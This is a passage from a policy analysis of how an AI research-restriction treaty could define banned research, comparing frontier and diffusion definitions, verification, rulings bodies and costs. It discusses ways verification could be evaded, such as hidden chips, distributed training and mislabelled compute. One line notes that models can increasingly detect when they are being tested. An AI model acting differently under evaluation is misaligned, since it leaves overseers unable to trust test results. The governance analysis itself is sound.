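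| Research | Frontier definition | Diffusion definition | Tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number compression (quantization) and pruning | Permitted: the compressed model is normally no better than the original | Restricted if it halves the cost of running a model at L | Supervised |
| Cheaper inference (running an unchanged model at lower cost) | Permitted: it neither creates nor modifies a system | Restricted if it halves the cost of running an open-weight model at L | Supervised |
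| Training on consumer hardware | Permitted unless it also helps somebody pass the reference level | Restricted if it halves the cost of reaching L | Banned if it could produce near-frontier models, supervised if it could only reach L |
| Training spread over many sites | Permitted: one data centre with the same chips does at least as well | Usually permitted: it lets groups pool their chips but does not make training cheaper | Banned if it could produce near-frontier models |
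| Architecture that helps only at large scale | Restricted if a run under the cap could use it to pass the reference level | Permitted unless L is close to the level of the best models | Banned if it helps under the cap |
| Replication and publication of a known method | Permitted if the method is already public; restricted if it was secret and would help others pass the reference level | Permitted if already public; restricted if it was secret and would halve other actors' costs | Free if already public, otherwise reviewed before publication |
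| Small medical model distilled from a general one | Permitted: it is not a general-purpose system | Permitted unless the model itself reaches L | Free after a test |

Neither sample clause covers training spread over many sites, although it is among the greatest dangers to a treaty that relies on finding large clusters. The treaty therefore needs a separate clause on verification.

The ruling on large-scale architectures also has a gap. The sample frontier clause covers only what a method could do within the treaty's training limits, so it permits work on methods that help only above those limits. A state that left the treaty could use such methods, even though no lawful developer could.

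Cheaper inference can raise the measured frontier when a test allows each model a fixed amount of money per question, because an unchanged model can then reason for longer and score higher. Fixing the number of operations instead would avoid this for methods that only make each operation cheaper.

#### Quantization

Developers often store each weight of a model as a 16-bit number. Quantization replaces it with a shorter one. A common method divides the weights into small groups and approximates each weight w as

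w ≈ s × q

where q is a whole number and s is a scale that the group shares. With 4 bits, q can take 16 values, such as those from −8 to 7. If s is 0.02, a weight of 0.067 becomes 3 × 0.02, or 0.06. Pruning instead removes the weights that matter least.

Suppose an open-weight model at level L has a trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, its weights take up 2,000 gigabytes, too much for the 1,280 gigabytes of memory in the largest unmonitored cluster. At 4 bits each, they take up about 500 gigabytes and fit on seven H100s instead of 25, which lowers the cost of the chips from about $780,000 to $220,000. The model also needs some working memory, so these figures are minimums.

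Under a frontier definition, this research is legal, because rounding a model's weights does not normally make it more capable. The exception is research on *training* with shorter numbers. Scher and colleagues rate a chip by multiplying its operations per second by the length of the numbers it handles, so a chip that performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same rating. Their estimate that the largest unmonitored cluster would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP assumes 8-bit numbers. If researchers learned to train well with 4-bit numbers, a cluster of suitable chips with the same rating could reach 10^24 FLOP in about one year. That is a reason to restrict research on low-precision training under the verification clause.

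Under a diffusion definition, whether compression research is restricted depends on who has the weights. If a company compresses a closed model that only it can run, no other actor gains the model, though customers may pay less. If the weights are public, compression lets everyone who can afford seven chips but not 25 run the model. But 4-bit methods already exist, so a new method should be compared with those rather than with the uncompressed model. Going from 4 bits to 3 saves a quarter of the memory, which is not enough to trigger the clause. A method that reached 2 bits while keeping the model above L would halve the memory, which would trigger it.

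MIRI's two drafts differ on quantization. The version on the If Anyone Builds It website restricts gains in the efficiency of AI use, and it seems to cover quantization, which changes a model's parameters, as Article II requires. The November report addresses the computation needed to *develop* a system, so compressing a finished model would normally be legal under it.

A compression method that a student invents on a tiny, harmless model may also work on a dangerous one. An exemption for all experiments on small models would cover most of the field, but requiring a license for each one would overwhelm reviewers with routine engineering. A reasonable ruling under the tiers is to allow the experiments without a license and review a method before publication only if it beats the best public compression method by a stated margin.

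#### The medical model

A hospital group wants a program that summarises X-ray reports and flags urgent cases. It buys two billion tokens of answers from a closed general model above L and uses them to train an open-weight model with three billion parameters. The training takes about 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1/250 of the compute at which monitoring would begin.

The frontier definition clearly allows the hospital's project, because the sample clause covers only general-purpose systems and the November version of Article VIII names medical diagnosis among the applications it permits. Inspectors could check that the student is a medical system by comparing its scores in programming and other unrelated subjects before and after training. If those scores rose sharply, the hospital has trained a general assistant and mislabeled it. Even then, a model of this size would be very unlikely to pass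 the reference level.

Under a diffusion definition that sets L at the point where a model can help someone make a biological weapon, inspectors have to look at what the student learned, not just whether it is labelled "medical". The X-ray program should pass once a test with its safeguards removed confirms that it is below L. A program trained on the same teacher's answers about growing and modifying dangerous viruses might fail, although it is just as small, specialised and far from the frontier.

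MIRI's draft would not reliably restrict the virus program, because its exemption encourages work on drug discovery and depends on whether research advances *general* abilities. That exemption is sensible in a treaty against superintelligence, but a drafter concerned with biological weapons should not copy it, because a narrow model can be dangerous in that field.

### Who makes the rulings

Scher and colleagues give this job to a Research Controls division within the agreement's technical body, to which every member state sends a representative. The division classifies restricted research as either controlled, which states must monitor, or prohibited, which they must prevent. It also answers questions from researchers, organisations and governments about the boundaries.

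The technical body can also change the definition, but any member of the Executive Council, at first the United States or China, can veto the change. If waiting would pose a security risk, the technical body's Director-General may redraw the boundary of restricted research immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. That is long enough to halt a project while the council deliberates, but a single veto then ends the restriction. The draft also omits Article VIII from the list of articles whose definitions the technical body may ordinarily propose to change, although Article VIII refers back to that procedure.

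The definition needs some flexibility because nobody can list future methods in advance. But a body that can rewrite the definition could gradually turn a treaty that limits the best achievable capability into one that limits how many actors reach it, without new negotiations. The treaty itself should therefore state the aim and leave the division to apply it. Article VIII also sets no deadline for answering a researcher's question and provides no appeal against the answer, though both would be easy to add.

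#### The whitelist and the carve-outs

A list of approved techniques reverses the burden of proof for larger training runs. Inspectors from the United States and China must be present for runs above 10^22 FLOP, and either country's inspectors can withhold approval. They check that the code uses only listed techniques, so a developer cannot exploit doubt about whether a new method counts as restricted. According to Scher, this kind of check would also stop a secret project from developing a method on a few hidden chips and then scaling it up in a large monitored data centre. It would not stop the project from using the method on its hidden chips.

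The Director-General can grant carve-outs for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, again subject to a veto. A carve-out may allow a supervised run above 10^24 FLOP or create a presumption of approval for a smaller run. The hospital in the example needs neither, because its run is far below the monitoring line. Carve-outs for larger runs deserve more suspicion, because a company that wants to train a general model has a strong reason to describe it as something else.

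#### "Born secret" as a precedent

American nuclear law goes further than MIRI's draft. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on producing fissionable material and using it for power, unless a commission decided that publication was safe. Such information is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private researcher discovers it by accident, which is why people call the rule "born secret". Congress loosened it in 1954 so that a civilian nuclear industry could develop.

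An AI version would make a new training method secret until the Research Controls division released it. That would help a diffusion treaty most, because the division would act before a method could spread. It would also cover far more people, since thousands of engineers make AI training slightly more efficient every year, while few private researchers discover a bomb design by accident. The draft by Scher and colleagues instead leaves research unrestricted unless it meets the definition, and has states set up secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries.

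The history of nuclear secrecy suggests that withholding a single result can matter. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, recount how physicists led by Leo Szilard kept several papers out of print before the American government demanded secrecy. One of them, withheld in 1940, indicated that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists rejected graphite after a faulty measurement and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Secrecy worked partly because of that error, and a treaty cannot rely on rivals making similar ones.

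US courts have not settled whether born secrecy is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an account of how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Mark and Scher conclude that classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A paper that gave attackers a recipe for reaching L might meet that standard. A paper that reported one more modest efficiency gain probably would not, even if a hundred such gains together would raise the frontier a long way. US courts might therefore limit a research treaty that the United States had signed.

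### How each definition fails over time

A frontier definition can fail even if the frontier doesn't advance, because permitted research can keep shrinking the cluster needed to match existing models. A model that needs 10^25 FLOP would take 16 H100s about 20 years to train. If cheaper methods halved that requirement every year, after five years the same cluster could train the model in seven and a half months. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), better algorithms are likely to make superintelligence achievable on widely accessible hardware in the long run.

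The parties would have to measure this to notice it. Inspectors could reproduce one old model every year with the best public methods and record how much computation it took. They could also test models from lawful medium-sized runs, since an unexplained gain would suggest somebody had found a better method. Scher treats such gains as grounds for investigation, not as proof, partly because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

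A diffusion definition with a fixed level fails in the opposite direction, by covering more and more ordinary work. Suppose the cost of reaching L falls from $10 million to $10,000 through cheaper chips and methods that the treaty failed to stop. A clause that once applied to a few well-funded organisations now also applies to a student who has found a way to save $5,000. The division could see the warning signs in its own files, as the number of cases rose, applicants' budgets shrank, and fewer and fewer rulings made any difference to who could reach L.

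At that point the parties could let the clause lapse for that level and spend the money on defence. A treaty could make this automatic, for example once a thousand actors can reach L. But that would tempt a government that disliked the clause to help others reach L, so it is probably safer to let the council decide.

#### Levels that move

The parties could avoid this growth by tying L to the frontier, say 20 points below the best model on some scale. If the best model rose from 90 to 120, L would rise from 70 to 100, and research that helps more actors reach 80 would become legal. That suits a government that wants to preserve a lead, but not one that fears biological attacks, because a model at 80 is as useful to an attacker as before unless defences have improved. If a frontier ban succeeds, the best model stays at 90, so L stays at 70, just as a fixed level would.

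A level can also move with evidence about safety. In Kaplan's account of OpenAI's proposal for "common limits", each company would commit not to pass a given limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Lifland and colleagues define pacing by when AIs above a specified level are developed, so the date changes rather than the level. The same idea would work for diffusion. For example, L might rise only after companies that sell synthetic DNA had begun screening every order. Someone would have to certify that the milestone had been reached, and companies waiting to publish would press for early certification.

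### A few large projects or many small ones

A verifier trying to limit the best achievable capability can start with a small group of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. If a screening method flags 1% of innocent people, checking 5,000 researchers produces 50 false alarms, while checking 10 million people produces 100,000.

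The methods used on the smaller group can be intrusive. Scher and colleagues would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. *Article IX* of the website's draft adds monitoring of the researchers' whereabouts, a measure the November report leaves out.

Counting people exaggerates the difference, however. Methods spread mainly through publication, which is easy to see. The International Atomic Energy Agency already collects open scientific literature as part of its inspections, and Scher suggests doing the same for AI. A diffusion verifier could therefore focus on papers, code and model releases instead of searching millions of homes. It would still miss privately shared methods and small training runs.

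Frontier verification is also harder than one might expect with so few companies, because their research has many purposes. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing work, sort it into capabilities and other uses, and publish the totals. Each report would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random in proportion to the computation they used. If 5% of the non-capabilities computation was mislabelled, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 79% of the time. If 1% was mislabelled, it would do so 26% of the time. Dean and Larsen think further measures could hold the error to about 6% even when companies try to cheat, but they admit that capabilities work is hard to define crisply.

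In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) treat work that needs little computation as negligible. That is reasonable for a rule about how companies divide their chips, but it would leave a serious gap in a treaty that bans research, because developers can work out many innovations on a handful of chips.

Automation would weaken every method that relies on watching people. Once AI systems do most AI research, a verifier has to find the computers they run on, and copies of a small model can run on consumer hardware. A frontier treaty would then require much the same search for small, hidden projects as a diffusion treaty. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes verifying a research ban as one of the plan's weak points even when the researchers are human.

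### Costs to academic, safety and privacy research

A diffusion definition would burden university researchers more than a frontier definition would. Few of them can train a model near the frontier, but many publish methods that work on modest hardware, which a diffusion clause restricts. Pre-publication review would delay their papers, and a vague boundary would discourage students from entering the field. Scher replies that governments already limit other research, and that export controls forbid some academics from discussing their work with certain foreign nationals. This shows that universities can operate under restrictions, though export controls affect far fewer researchers than a rule on AI efficiency would.

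Scher and colleagues hope the restriction will do negligible damage outside AI but accept that it may have to be somewhat broad within AI. If the division published its rulings and its reasons for them, researchers could at least predict future rulings.

Safety research is harder to separate, because work that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable too. Dean and Larsen count work with both effects as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield would also rather restrict too much than too little, but they exempt narrow safety work, partly so that companies can use their remaining computation to make models safer. They would drop this exemption if it made the rule too hard to apply. MIRI's exemption lists safety evaluations, which test finished models, but not the training experiments that alignment research also needs. A tiered treaty could put those experiments in the controlled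 class, where researchers could continue them under supervision and share results with other approved laboratories.

Privacy research suffers mainly from limits on small and scattered hardware. A hospital that runs a compressed model on its own computer does not have to send patients' records to an outside company. Several hospitals can also train a model together by exchanging weight updates while each keeps its records on site, which is a form of distributed training. The website's draft restricts that research outright, while the narrower wording of the November report would leave most hospital projects alone. But a method for linking ten hospitals may also link a hundred hidden clusters. The division could approve the hospitals' project but withhold the parts of the method that make it work at larger scale, if those parts can be separated from the rest.

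Enforcement also intrudes on privacy. Scher lists software that monitors employees' computers, automated code review, and classifiers that screen what people ask AI systems. Scher prefers automated checks that pass a case to a human only when necessary, and warns that without safeguards governments could use the same tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. This danger grows with the number of people the definition covers, which is a strong reason to keep any diffusion clause narrow and to set L no lower than the feared harm requires.
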